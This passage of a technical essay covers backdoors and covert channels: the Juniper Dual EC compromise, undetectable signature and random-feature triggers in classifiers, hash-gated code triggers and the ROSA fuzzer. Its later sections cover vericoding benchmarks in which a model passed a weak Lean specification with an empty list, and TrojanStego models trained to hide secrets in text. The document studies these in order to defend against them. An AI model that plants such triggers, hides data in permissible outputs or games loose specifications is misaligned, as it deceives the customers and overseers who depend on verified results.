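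In a unique signature scheme, the public check accepts only one signature per message, so anyone can rule out a hidden choice. RSA signatures with fixed padding are unique when the public key is properly formed. Berndt and Liśkiewicz credit Ateniese, Magri and Venturi with proving in 2015 that unique signatures resist substitution attacks, provided that every signature the altered program produces is valid. Creating the key still requires a random choice, which a hostile author could exploit.

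### Reverse firewalls

Another defence keeps the random choice but has a different machine make it again. This machine, called a reverse firewall, sits between a possibly hostile program and the network and re-randomises what the program sends out.

ElGamal encryption, which uses the same kind of keys as the signature scheme, allows this. To encrypt a message m for the owner of public key k, the program picks a random r and sends the pair (wʳ, m·kʳ). The firewall picks its own random number s, multiplies the first part by wˢ and the second by kˢ, and forwards (wʳ⁺ˢ, m·kʳ⁺ˢ), which is also a valid encryption of m.

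With the numbers used before, the program encrypts the message 3 with r = 7 and produces (17, 13). If the firewall picks s = 2, it multiplies the first number by 5² = 2 and the second by 8² = 18 (mod 23) and sends (11, 4). Both pairs decrypt to 3. As long as s is uniformly random, r + s modulo 22 is too, so the program's choice of r does not affect what an eavesdropper sees.

The firewall needs only the public key, so it can't read the messages even if it is compromised. But it must have its own source of good randomness and must not collude with the program's author. It also can't stop the program from leaking through the number, length or timing of its messages unless it regulates those too.

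Many schemes don't allow an outsider to re-randomise a message. Shared-key encryption usually includes a check against tampering, so the receiver would reject a ciphertext the firewall had changed. The firewall cannot simply alter an ElGamal signature either, because finding the new y requires the secret key.

For signatures, the firewall can take part in choosing r. The program first sends it X = wʳ. The firewall replies with a random number t, and the program must sign with r + t. The firewall then checks that the x in the finished signature equals X·wᵗ. The program can't choose the final value, because it committed to r before seeing t. It could still fake a crash whenever F of the finished signature doesn't match the next key bit, then start again. This brings back the biased attack, but about half of signing attempts would fail, which should be noticeable.

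### Dual EC in Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These devices also run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) reconstructed what had happened by reverse-engineering many versions of the software.

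One of the two faults was an ordinary back door in the password check for remote logins. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic. To create it, the intruder changed only some constants in a random number generator called Dual EC and the test values used to check its output. The US National Security Agency designed Dual EC, and the standards institute NIST published it as a standard.

Dual EC uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result is infeasible. Starting from a secret state s₀, and writing x(·) for a point's first coordinate, the generator computes:

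```
s1 = x(s0 P)      r1 = x(s1 Q)
s2 = x(s1 P)      r2 = x(s2 Q)
output = last 30 bytes of r1, then 2 bytes of r2
```

Shumow and Ferguson showed in 2007 that anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can predict the generator's output. The output reveals nearly all of the point s₁Q. Multiplying that point by d gives s₁P, whose first coordinate is s₂, the next secret state. The output omits two of the 32 bytes of r₁, so the attacker has to try 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities and use the last two bytes of the output to identify the right one. No one has publicly shown how to do this knowing only P and Q, but whoever chooses Q can choose it in a way that lets them know d.

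Juniper said in 2013 that ScreenOS was safe because it used a Q that Juniper had generated instead of NIST's, and because it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, ANSI X9.31. The second generator would have hidden the bytes the attack needs, but it never ran. A function filled a shared buffer with 32 bytes from Dual EC and set a counter to 32. The loop that should have replaced those bytes with X9.31 output ran only while the counter was below 32, so the caller received the raw Dual EC bytes.

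### How the choices combined

To set up a VPN connection, the two sides follow a protocol called IKE. Each side sends a nonce that an eavesdropper can usually read, and a public value computed from a private random number. ScreenOS took both its nonce and its private number from the generator. An attacker who knows d can recover the generator's state from the nonce, run the generator forward to get the private number, and compute the keys that protect the traffic.

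*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later version of the study, explains how much the attack depended on small decisions such as nonce length. The attack becomes impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes of output. ScreenOS 6.1 used 20-byte nonces, as most IKE devices do, but version 6.2 used 32-byte nonces. The researchers know of no cryptographic advantage to nonces longer than 20 bytes.

The order in which the generator produced numbers also mattered, because the attacker can run it forward but not backward. Version 6.2 began to generate nonces in advance and gave them priority over private numbers. As a result, a connection's nonce was often generated before its private number, and the attacker could decrypt that connection without seeing any others.

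| Choice | Relation to the standards and Juniper's stated design | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 32-byte nonces | IKE permits 8 to 256 bytes | reveals enough output to recover the state |
| Preparing nonces first | an internal matter that leaves the format of the messages unchanged | exposes single connections |
| Juniper's own Q | differs from NIST's value, but matches Juniper's 2013 statement | safe only if nobody knows d |
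| Skipping X9.31 | contradicts Juniper's 2013 statement | releases raw Dual EC output |
| Replacing Juniper's Q | unauthorised, according to Juniper | may let the intruder predict the generator |

An attempt to prove that the generator's output came from X9.31 would have failed and exposed the faulty loop. The nonce length and the order of preparation would have passed a check against the IKE standard. An attempt to prove that the code implemented Dual EC correctly would have succeeded for any value of the constant Q, including the intruder's.

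The researchers tested the attack on a Juniper device they bought. They replaced Q with a point for which they knew d, and decrypted a VPN connection after observing only that connection. In the older version of IKE, encrypting the nonces with a public key stopped the attack, and a strong password shared in advance still protected the traffic. The newer version, IKEv2, was vulnerable no matter how the two sides authenticated each other.

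### What remains unknown about intent

Checkoway and colleagues date the unauthorised change of Q to 2012, but they found that ScreenOS had been vulnerable since 2008 to anyone who knew d for Juniper's original Q. Juniper has not shown how it generated that point, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone knew d. A company can avoid this doubt by deriving Q from a public phrase with a published procedure, which keeps it from choosing a point with a known d.

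Dual EC, the faulty loop, the longer nonces and the queue of prepared nonces arrived in a single release in 2008. This looks suspicious because the attack on single connections needed all four, but each also has a plausible innocent explanation. The nonces may have become longer because the generator had started to produce 32 bytes at a time, preparing them in advance makes connections faster, and the loop's reuse of a shared counter is a common programming mistake. The researchers worked from the finished software, which doesn't record why anybody made a change. Juniper has declined to say more about the intrusion, and nobody has publicly established who replaced Q or whether the 2008 changes were deliberate.

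## A classifier with a trigger that testing cannot find

Customers who order a machine-learning classifier rarely know the right answer for every possible input, so they usually specify how accurate it must be on typical ones. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on labelled applications it has set aside, and accepts the model if it makes few enough mistakes.

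This requirement leaves open what the model does with inputs too rare to appear in the test. If the model misjudges one application in a million, a test on 10,000 applications has about a 99% chance of missing the fault. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor as any procedure that picks, for a hostile purpose, one of the many functions accurate enough to pass the test. The bank's supplier could pick a model that approves any application after a slight change, such as different final digits in the loan amount, and then sell applicants the details of the change.

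### A trigger that only the author can sign

The simplest construction in the 2022 paper adds a secret check to a finished network. The network's author divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The check succeeds if, in every group, the count of non-negative numbers is odd where the bit is 1 and even where it is 0. With three groups and the secret bits 1, 1 and 0, an input with counts of 3, 2 and 4 fails only in the second group, so reversing the sign of one number there makes it pass. The author has to change at most n signs to pass the check, plus one more to select the network's answer. An input passes by chance with probability 1 in 2ⁿ.

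Anyone who reads the network can find the secret bits, and anyone who collects enough triggering inputs can work them out. Goldwasser and colleagues solve the second problem with a digital signature. The author keeps the signing key and puts only the public key into the model. The model reads each input as three parts: the main content w, a bit y and a string σ. It then follows this rule:

```
if σ is a valid signature on (w, y):  give the answer that y selects
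otherwise:                            answer as the original model would
```

To use the trigger, the author signs w and y together and replaces σ with the signature. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input and leaves w unchanged. The input therefore needs at least n + 1 bits that can change without anyone noticing.

According to their theorem, such a backdoor exists for every training procedure if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist. In such a scheme, no efficient attacker can produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many others. This assumption is mild by cryptographic standards, because one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) are enough to build these schemes.

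The theorem guarantees that the backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Black-box undetectable means that no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers can tell the altered model from the original. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. For the same reason, the backdoor is non-replicable, which means that an applicant who buys one altered application can't use it to make another.

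Training the model a little further might not destroy the trigger for the bank. The paper also shows how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. A customer who noticed that further training had no effect might become suspicious.

### When the customer can read every weight

A customer who inspects the model may recognise the signature check, because ordinary training doesn't produce one. White-box undetectability is the stronger requirement that no efficient tester can tell an altered model from an honestly trained one, even when given the model's complete description, including every weight.

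Goldwasser and colleagues do this for Random Fourier Features, a training method that leaves the network's first layer random. The method draws vectors gᵢ from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and computes a feature cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) from each, where x is the input and bᵢ is a random offset. Training sets only the weight of each feature, and the classifier's output is the sign of the weighted sum.

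A cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a cycle. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. The author draws the vectors so that, for one secret vector k, every gᵢ·k is close to a half plus some whole number. Adding k to an input then reverses the sign of every feature and of their sum, which reverses the answer.

To detect the tampering, a tester would have to distinguish these vectors from honestly drawn ones. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of those problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The supplier otherwise runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. As with ciphertexts and signatures, the hidden choice is in the random numbers, so a proof that the supplier followed the training procedure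 doesn't rule out tampering unless it also covers where those numbers came from.

The proof covers only particular training methods because it needs an honest method that draws part of the network from a known distribution, and a second distribution that looks the same but has a trapdoor. All later steps are identical, so a test that could distinguish the finished networks could also distinguish the random vectors. The first layer also has to stay fixed, whereas most networks start with random weights and then adjust all of them. Adjusting the first layer could spoil the relationship between the vectors and k and so stop the trigger from working, though it would not make the tampering easier to detect. The paper gives a second example, for networks with one hidden layer of a more common type, and leaves triggers that survive full training as an open problem.

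| | Signature trigger | Random-feature trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | any classifier | networks with one hidden layer of fixed random features |
| What the author changes | adds a signature check | the random numbers |
| Tester who can only query the model | cannot detect it | cannot detect it |
| Tester who can read the model | may see the check but cannot trigger it | cannot detect it |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | certain lattice problems are hard |
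| Somebody who sees an input before and after the change | cannot make another | can subtract to get k and trigger any input |

### Deeper networks and stronger guarantees

The backdoor in the 2022 paper is undetectable, but it gives its author no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key k can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the backdoor author's.

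The paper's own construction works in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness values. The network's author plants a vector z such that any input x and the very different input x + z produce almost the same output. This is the opposite of the loan trigger, where nearly identical inputs get different answers, but it could still cause false alarms or missed detections.

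Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, because the first layer maps a large space into a smaller one, so the existence of a pair does not reveal tampering. Finding a pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and the author knows one only because the author chose z first and drew the matrix to suit it. Even testers with unlimited computing power have an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, in telling the altered network from an honest one. That bound is 1% if the first layer takes in 10,000 times as many numbers as it puts out, but 10% if it takes in only 100 times as many, so the guarantee is weak unless the compression is severe.

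Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss attempts to cover more practical models. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box backdoors to some language models with a technique for scrambling programs, but the technique is far too slow for practical use, and the honest models must also contain scrambled circuits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) constructs backdoors for image classifiers that are already trained, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports experiments in which a backdoor survived several defences applied after training. Both papers target more realistic classifiers, but neither presents a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with unlimited computing power.

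### The same trigger in ordinary code

A programmer can build a similar trigger with one comparison. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits and is infeasible to reverse. Suppose the login manager contains these lines:

```
if SHA256(request) == stored_constant:
    return the accounts in an order that encodes the password
else:
    return the accounts in ascending order
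```

A reviewer can see the branch and the constant but can't compute the request that triggers the branch. A random request has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching. The author has to choose a long, unpredictable trigger, because the reviewer could find a common word by hashing a dictionary. The right request is enough to activate the branch, whereas a trigger in a chip's unused states needs a physical fault.

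Anyone who records the triggering request can send it again, unless the author has the program check a signature on something that changes each time, such as a session number. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) found a signature check in the backdoor that an attacker hid in xz, a widely used compression tool. The program contains only the public key, so only someone with the private key can activate the backdoor. A reviewer who notices such a check still has to judge whether it belongs there, because legitimate programs also compare hashes and verify signatures, for example to check passwords or software updates.

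The proof succeeds because the login manager's specification accepts any order. The prover checks the case where the hash matches and the case where it doesn't. The specification permits the list in both, so the prover never has to work out which request matches.

This also makes a proof much stronger than a test when the specification forbids what the branch does. If the first branch gave an ordinary user administrator rights, testers would almost certainly never reach it, but the proof would fail because the prover can't rule out a request that triggers it. If the specification permits the branch, the integrity form of noninterference may still detect it.

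### Searching for triggers with a fuzzer

Without a suitable specification, a customer can still search for triggers by fuzzing, which tests a program automatically on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, but a well-made backdoor doesn't cause them. Kokkonis and colleagues built ROSA to look instead for inputs with unexpected effects. In one example, somebody adds the universal password "let_me_in" to sudo, a Unix tool that runs commands with another user's rights. Sudo responds to every other wrong password with an error message, but runs the command when given this one.

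ROSA first spends a minute collecting inputs that take different paths through the program, then fuzzes the program for much longer. It matches each new input to the collected input with the most similar path and compares the kinds of system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) that the program makes for the two. If the kinds of calls differ, ROSA reports the new input, and a person spends about two minutes deciding whether the difference is suspicious.

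The researchers tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, seven authentic and ten synthetic. They ran it ten times on each, for eight hours per run, and ten more times on a backdoor in a Belkin router with better starting inputs. ROSA succeeded in 156 of the 180 runs, or 87%, and took an hour and a half on average. It found every backdoor at least once, but it found the Belkin one only with the better starting inputs, in seven of those ten runs. A person had to check an average of seven inputs per run. Stringer, an older tool that looks for suspicious text in the program, found four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings to check.

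In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never produced a triggering input, and ROSA recognised the trigger whenever the fuzzer did produce one. The method therefore assumes that a fuzzer can reach the trigger. Modern fuzzers can find "let_me_in" because they split the comparison into single characters and detect each correct one. This takes at most 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, whereas guessing the whole password at once could take 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹. Hashing the password prevents this character-by-character search, because a guess with eight correct characters has a completely different hash from the right password. Kokkonis and colleagues list hashing and cryptography among the obstacles to fuzzing, and they left the xz backdoor out of their tests because a fuzzer would have to break the signature scheme. The 87% figure is therefore not an estimate for triggers like the ones above.

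ROSA also assumes that the backdoor makes different kinds of system calls from normal operation. This was true of every backdoor in the tests, but the login manager could return its accounts in any order using the same calls. For triggers that a fuzzer can't reach, the researchers suggest also analyzing the code for suspicious obstacles. An unexplained signature check might then reveal the backdoor even if nobody could activate it.

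### Requirements that cover every input

Just as a specification can forbid a hidden branch in ordinary software, a requirement on all inputs, not just typical ones, can forbid a hidden trigger in a classifier. The bank can't list the right decision for every possible application, but it could require that a slight change to an application never change the decision, a property called robustness. The signature trigger violates this requirement.

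A classifier that must answer yes or no cannot be strictly robust if a series of tiny changes can turn an application it approves into one it rejects, because at least one of those changes must flip the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues mention classifiers that may answer "don't know" near the boundary, and models that return a score instead of a decision.

Even a reasonable robustness requirement may be impossible to check. Suppose an honest training method always produces robust models, and an author can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in them. Any efficient checker must then either approve models with backdoors or reject honest ones, because undetectability rules out an efficient test that reliably tells the two apart. This argument doesn't apply to the signature trigger if the checker can read the model. A customer might also avoid the problem by requiring a training method whose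 models are easier to verify.

The customer can instead control how the supplier trains the model. The supplier would have to prove that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, with random numbers that came from the customer or from several parties who don't all collude. This would block the random-feature trigger, but it would require considerably more computation than training alone. It also assumes that the customer already knows which algorithm to use and is paying only for computing power, which isn't true of a bank that hires a company for its expertise.

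### Removing a trigger without finding it

A customer may be able to get safe answers from a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. One method averages the model's answers to several copies of the input, each with random noise added. This relies on the trigger making only a small change to the input. An author who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that makes a larger change, or corrupt the answers to all inputs near a chosen target.

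Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2024 how to score a suspicious input x* without running the model on it or its neighbours. Suppose the customer knows that the correct score is roughly a linear function of the input. The customer picks two random points on a line through x*, runs the model on them, and extrapolates to x*. If the model gives 12 at a distance of 4 from x* and 16 at a distance of 6, the score rises by 2 per unit, so the score at x* should be 4. A planted score of 100 at x* makes no difference because the customer never runs the model there. The customer repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the results.

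The method works because each point on its own is as random as an ordinary test input, so the author can't corrupt many of these answers without failing the accuracy test. The customer has to choose the distances carefully, because picking points evenly along the line would produce too many near x*.

As inputs contain more numbers, the errors grow but the number of questions stays the same. For inputs of 100 numbers, the theorem requires the model to be 2,000 times as accurate on most inputs as the final answer needs to be. The author can still choose any answer within the final margin of error, which leaves some room for a covert channel. If the noise in the true scores is harmless, a more elaborate version uses fresh labelled examples to remove any systematic bias, although the author can still influence how widely the answers vary.

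The paper also shows how to clean a whole model when the correct answers depend mainly on a limited number of strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The customer queries the model to find which patterns matter, then measures the strength of each from fresh examples. The resulting model depends very little on which accurate model the author supplied.

These methods assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate, which the customer can test. They also assume that typical inputs are spread uniformly over a known range and that the correct answers have a simple form the customer knows in advance. Few of the tasks for which people buy large neural networks meet these conditions, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary. Some assumption about the correct answers is unavoidable. The researchers show that if those answers follow no pattern, the customer can learn nothing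 about x* from the model's answers elsewhere, and cleaning the model takes at least as much work as training a new one.

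## Language models that write code against a formal specification

Ordinary programs are easier to specify than classifiers, and language models can now write such programs together with proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a model writes code from a description in plain English. A person supplies a formal specification, the model supplies the code and the proof, and a proof checker decides whether the code meets the specification. The customer doesn't have to trust the model or read its code, but has to be sure that the specification requires the right thing.

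A benchmark published in September 2025 contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 7,141 in Lean. Its developers tested nine models on the specifications that passed their quality checks. If an attempt failed, the model received the checker's error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
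|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by at least one of the nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Solved by the best single model | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 31% (GPT-5) | 18% (GPT-5) |

These rates are a baseline from models now more than a year old, and performance was already rising quickly. On an earlier test, in which a model only adds the proof to existing Dafny code, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

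The Lean column leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, which allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of those, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so a high success rate can partly reflect poor specifications, though these tasks may also have been easier in other ways.

### An empty list that passes the proof

One of the Lean tasks, LC0033, is meant to produce a function that sorts a list of integers and removes duplicates. A test in the same file expects the result [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123] for a list that contains these six numbers, some of them more than once. Written out in words, the specification for an input list l has two conditions:

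```
for every x:  x is in the result  if and only if
              x is in l and x occurs exactly once in the result
the result is in ascending order
```

The model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and the proof passed. Both sides of the first condition are false for every x, because "x is in the result" is false when the result is empty, and x occurs zero times in it. The two sides therefore agree, and an empty list is trivially in order.

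The specification also accepts any selection of the distinct numbers in l, as long as they are in ascending order. If a number is missing from the result, both sides of the first condition are false, even if the number is in l, so the condition never forces the program to include anything. If a number is in the result, it must come from l and occur only once.

Six distinct numbers allow 2⁶ = 64 selections, and each selection has only one ascending order. The specification therefore permits 64 outputs, which can carry six bits. To send 101100, a program would keep the first, third and fourth numbers and return [0, 3, 5]. A receiver who knows the input can recover the bits.

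The mistake is that the first condition combines two requirements. If the specification required x to be in the result exactly when x is in l, and separately required every number in the result to occur only once, it would allow only the intended output.

A covert channel of six bits per call wouldn't last long, because users would notice the missing numbers. A latent trigger is more worrying, because the program could return the correct list until a particular number appears in the input, and then leave one number out. If the list contained blocked bank card numbers, a single omission might do harm, and the proof would still be valid.

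Bursuc and colleagues' standard set-up gives the model neither an English description nor the unit tests, so on LC0033 the model had only the formal task to go on, and the empty list satisfies it. They describe the case as a model exploiting an incomplete specification, but they also write that models "correctly" gave trivial solutions to weak Dafny specifications.

Among five randomly chosen successes inspected for each language and source, about 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Models had translated some of the weak specifications, but one, LC0033, came from CLEVER, an earlier benchmark with specifications written by people.

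The benchmark's software rejects answers that switch off the proof checker or replace the postcondition with "true", and it has caught some cheating. These checks can't reject an answer that returns the empty list, because the specification is unchanged and the proof is genuine.

### When a model writes the specification

A customer may also ask a model to write the specification, since writing one takes expertise. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this task with 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, the models read the English statement and wrote a Verus specification, using feedback from the verifier to improve their drafts.

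Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into a program that accepts or rejects particular inputs and outputs. They ran these programs on the official Codeforces tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break incorrect solutions. A specification passed if it accepted every valid input and correct output and rejected all others. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, other leading models on 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models on 21.5% to 25.5%. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

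To illustrate one kind of failure, they use a function that should return the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. A faulty specification requires only that the number be at the position returned. In the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the leftmost 20 is at position 1 (counting from 0), but this specification also accepts 2 and 3. A choice among three positions can carry up to 1.6 bits. Somebody who only wants to find a 20 would accept any of the three, so this gap would make a less noticeable covert channel than the one in LC0033.

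The benchmark tests whether a specification matches the problem's English description. That description may allow several answers, in which case even a model with a perfect score would write a specification that lets a hostile author of the code choose among them.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence of weak specifications. Six models wrote specifications for 164 small programming problems in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). A model then tried to prove that each specification accepted the correct outputs in about 756 tests per problem. Next, the model considered ten wrong outputs per problem, taken from deliberately altered versions of the correct program. If it judged that the specification accepted one of these, it tried to prove that too.

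The share of specifications that passed both stages ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. All 107 specifications that passed the first stage, which tested them on correct outputs, also passed the second, which tested them on wrong outputs. For these simple problems, the main obstacle was invalid Rocq code.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the 107 specifications had no gaps. The model didn't have to prove its judgments that a specification rejected a wrong output. The same model often failed to find proofs, and could prove that all the correct outputs were acceptable for only 50 of the 164 specifications written by experts. Ten wrong outputs would expose a specification like LC0033 only if one of them was a sorted list without duplicates that had something missing. Yang and colleagues also point out that simple programs leave little room for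 a specification to be too permissive.

### Specifications that repeat the program's mistakes

A model that sees the program before writing the specification may only describe what the program does. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs from programming contests. Each model received the program and its requirement in English, but was not told when the program was faulty. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against the model's specification.

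A faulty program should fail this check if the specification is faithful. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a faulty program can pass. A weak specification is too incomplete to rule out the fault, while a misled specification describes the faulty behaviour as intended.

| Specifications for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, so the program fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
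| Wrong, but the program still fails | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Weak, so the program passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Misled, so the program passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

In total, 185 specifications let a faulty program pass, and 111 of these were labelled misled. The labels are approximate because the automatic method that assigned them agreed only moderately with human judgement. But people who classified a sample of 150 specifications by hand also found more misled ones (48) than weak ones (27).

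Suppose a function should return the leftmost position that holds a number but returns the rightmost. A weak specification accepts any position that holds the number, while a misled specification wrongly requires the rightmost. The rule Henniger and colleagues propose, that every specification must allow only one output, would reject the weak specification and accept the misled one. A hostile author could therefore write the program first and let an honest model derive the specification from it. To catch this, somebody has to compare the specification with what the customer wanted.

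Judging specifications by how many programs they verify makes this problem worse. On the 500 correct programs, 22.7% of specifications led to a successful proof when the models had seen only the code, compared with 18.5% when the models had also seen the requirement.

One of these programs counts the cells in a rhombus with the formula 2n(n−1)+1, while the requirement describes how the rhombus grows layer by layer. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and Frama-C immediately proved that the two matched. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it defined the count layer by layer, and Frama-C couldn't prove that this definition agreed with the formula. The layer-by-layer specification is closer to what the customer asked for. With the copied specification, the program would have passed verification even if its formula had been wrong, because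 both contain the same formula.

Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications in response to the verifier. This raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25.0% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.5, however, the number of faithful specifications fell from 256 to 251. The researchers suggest that repeated revision may move a specification towards the faulty program.

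### Exploiting a gap and hiding something in it

The evidence so far shows that models sometimes give useless answers that satisfy a weak specification, and often write faulty specifications themselves. None of these four studies shows a model using a gap for a hidden purpose. LC0033's empty list carries no message, and one ordinary test would expose it. A model with a hidden purpose would have reason to return the expected answer almost every time.

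The studies weren't designed to detect hidden purposes either. A suitable experiment might give a model a secret, an incentive to pass it on, and a specification that accepts a list in any order. Researchers could then compare the verified programs it writes for different secrets. They would have to compare the programs themselves, because a secret written into the code is a planted message, which a noninterference proof doesn't detect.

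In the TrojanStego experiments of 2025, researchers trained language models to hide a 32-bit secret in the word choice of ordinary text, and recovered it with 87% accuracy from answers to new prompts. In verified code, the order of a list could carry a secret in the same way. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would hide data without being trained to.

### What a loose specification keeps out

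One argument for formal verification is that almost any specification protects a program against intruders who inject their own code. Suppose the specification forbids a service to return zero. An outsider who could make the service run any code could make it return zero, so a proof that it never returns zero also rules out such an outsider. Whoever writes the specification doesn't need to think of any particular attack.

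A proof that software meets its specification rules out an outsider who can run arbitrary code, if the proof covers the software that actually runs. This holds even for very loose specifications. For a service that adds positive numbers, a strict specification requires the correct sum for every request, but a loose one that requires only positive answers is also enough.

A hostile author can't hide anything in the answers under the strict specification, because it allows only one answer to each request. The loose one accepts any positive number as the sum of 2 and 3, so the author can encode data in the choice of number. If answers are 32-bit signed integers, there are 2,147,483,647 positive ones to choose from. Each reply can then carry almost 31 bits, and five replies are enough for a 128-bit key.

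Whoever writes the service can even give an outsider access by including an interpreter that runs any program the outsider sends but replaces any result of zero or less with 1. All answers would be positive, so the service would satisfy the loose specification, but the outsider's program could still read the service's secrets and return them as positive numbers. The argument rules out only intruders who can make the service do anything, including what the specification forbids.

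If a shopping agent's specification limits only how much it may spend, a proof that the agent meets it rules out a complete takeover, because anyone with full control could exceed the limit. But whoever writes the agent can still direct every purchase to a shop of their choice. A language model that writes the program can do the same, so a proof that the program meets a loose specification gives the customer little protection against the model.

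### What "verified" covered in libcrux

Even a strict specification protects the customer only if somebody has checked the code against it. A 2026 dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust by the company Cryspen, shows how much a claim of verification can leave out. The library includes an implementation of ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on a shared key that is meant to resist quantum computers. Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate the Rust code into F*, a language for writing proofs, and proves properties of the code there.

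On 5 February, the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's account a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that only some of libcrux's modules are verified, and that users also have to trust hax, F*, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. Cryspen doesn't prove that the compiled library is free of timing leaks. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and said that nobody had yet found one in the verified code.

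Bhargavan also described an older library, HACL*, which other projects have used for nine years. It consists of 245,000 lines of verified F*, which a compiler turns into C and assembly, and 1,800 lines of C that come with the compiler. Most of the bugs users reported were in those 1,800 lines. But the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change the code and the proofs.

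Symbolic Software replied that it had found three errors in the part of libcrux that Cryspen described as verified:

- The specification of one ML-KEM operation, which divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number, should add half the divisor before dividing. It adds 1,664 instead, a constant that belongs to the reverse operation. For d = 1, an input of 0 therefore gives 832 instead of 0.
- The specification of encryption adds two polynomials in different representations, because it omits the step that converts one of them.
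- A statement used in a proof claims that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, fit into a single bit.

In the first two cases, the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. A complete proof that they matched would have failed, revealing the mistake. Symbolic Software found that the default settings made F* accept the relevant proofs without checking them. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the modules as verified, although Bhargavan had written that the company carefully documents what it proves.

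*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's fuller study, counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but says the two projects differ in how clearly they document what the proofs cover and whether they run the proofs automatically. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports that hax can distort Rust code while translating it, so that F* checks something different from the original.

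Cryspen has conceded at least part of the criticism. A blog post hostile to the company, flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, quotes Bhargavan as telling *The Register*, "we did not do great with these advisories". He was talking about how Cryspen announced the vulnerabilities, so the remark doesn't settle the disagreement over what the company had verified.

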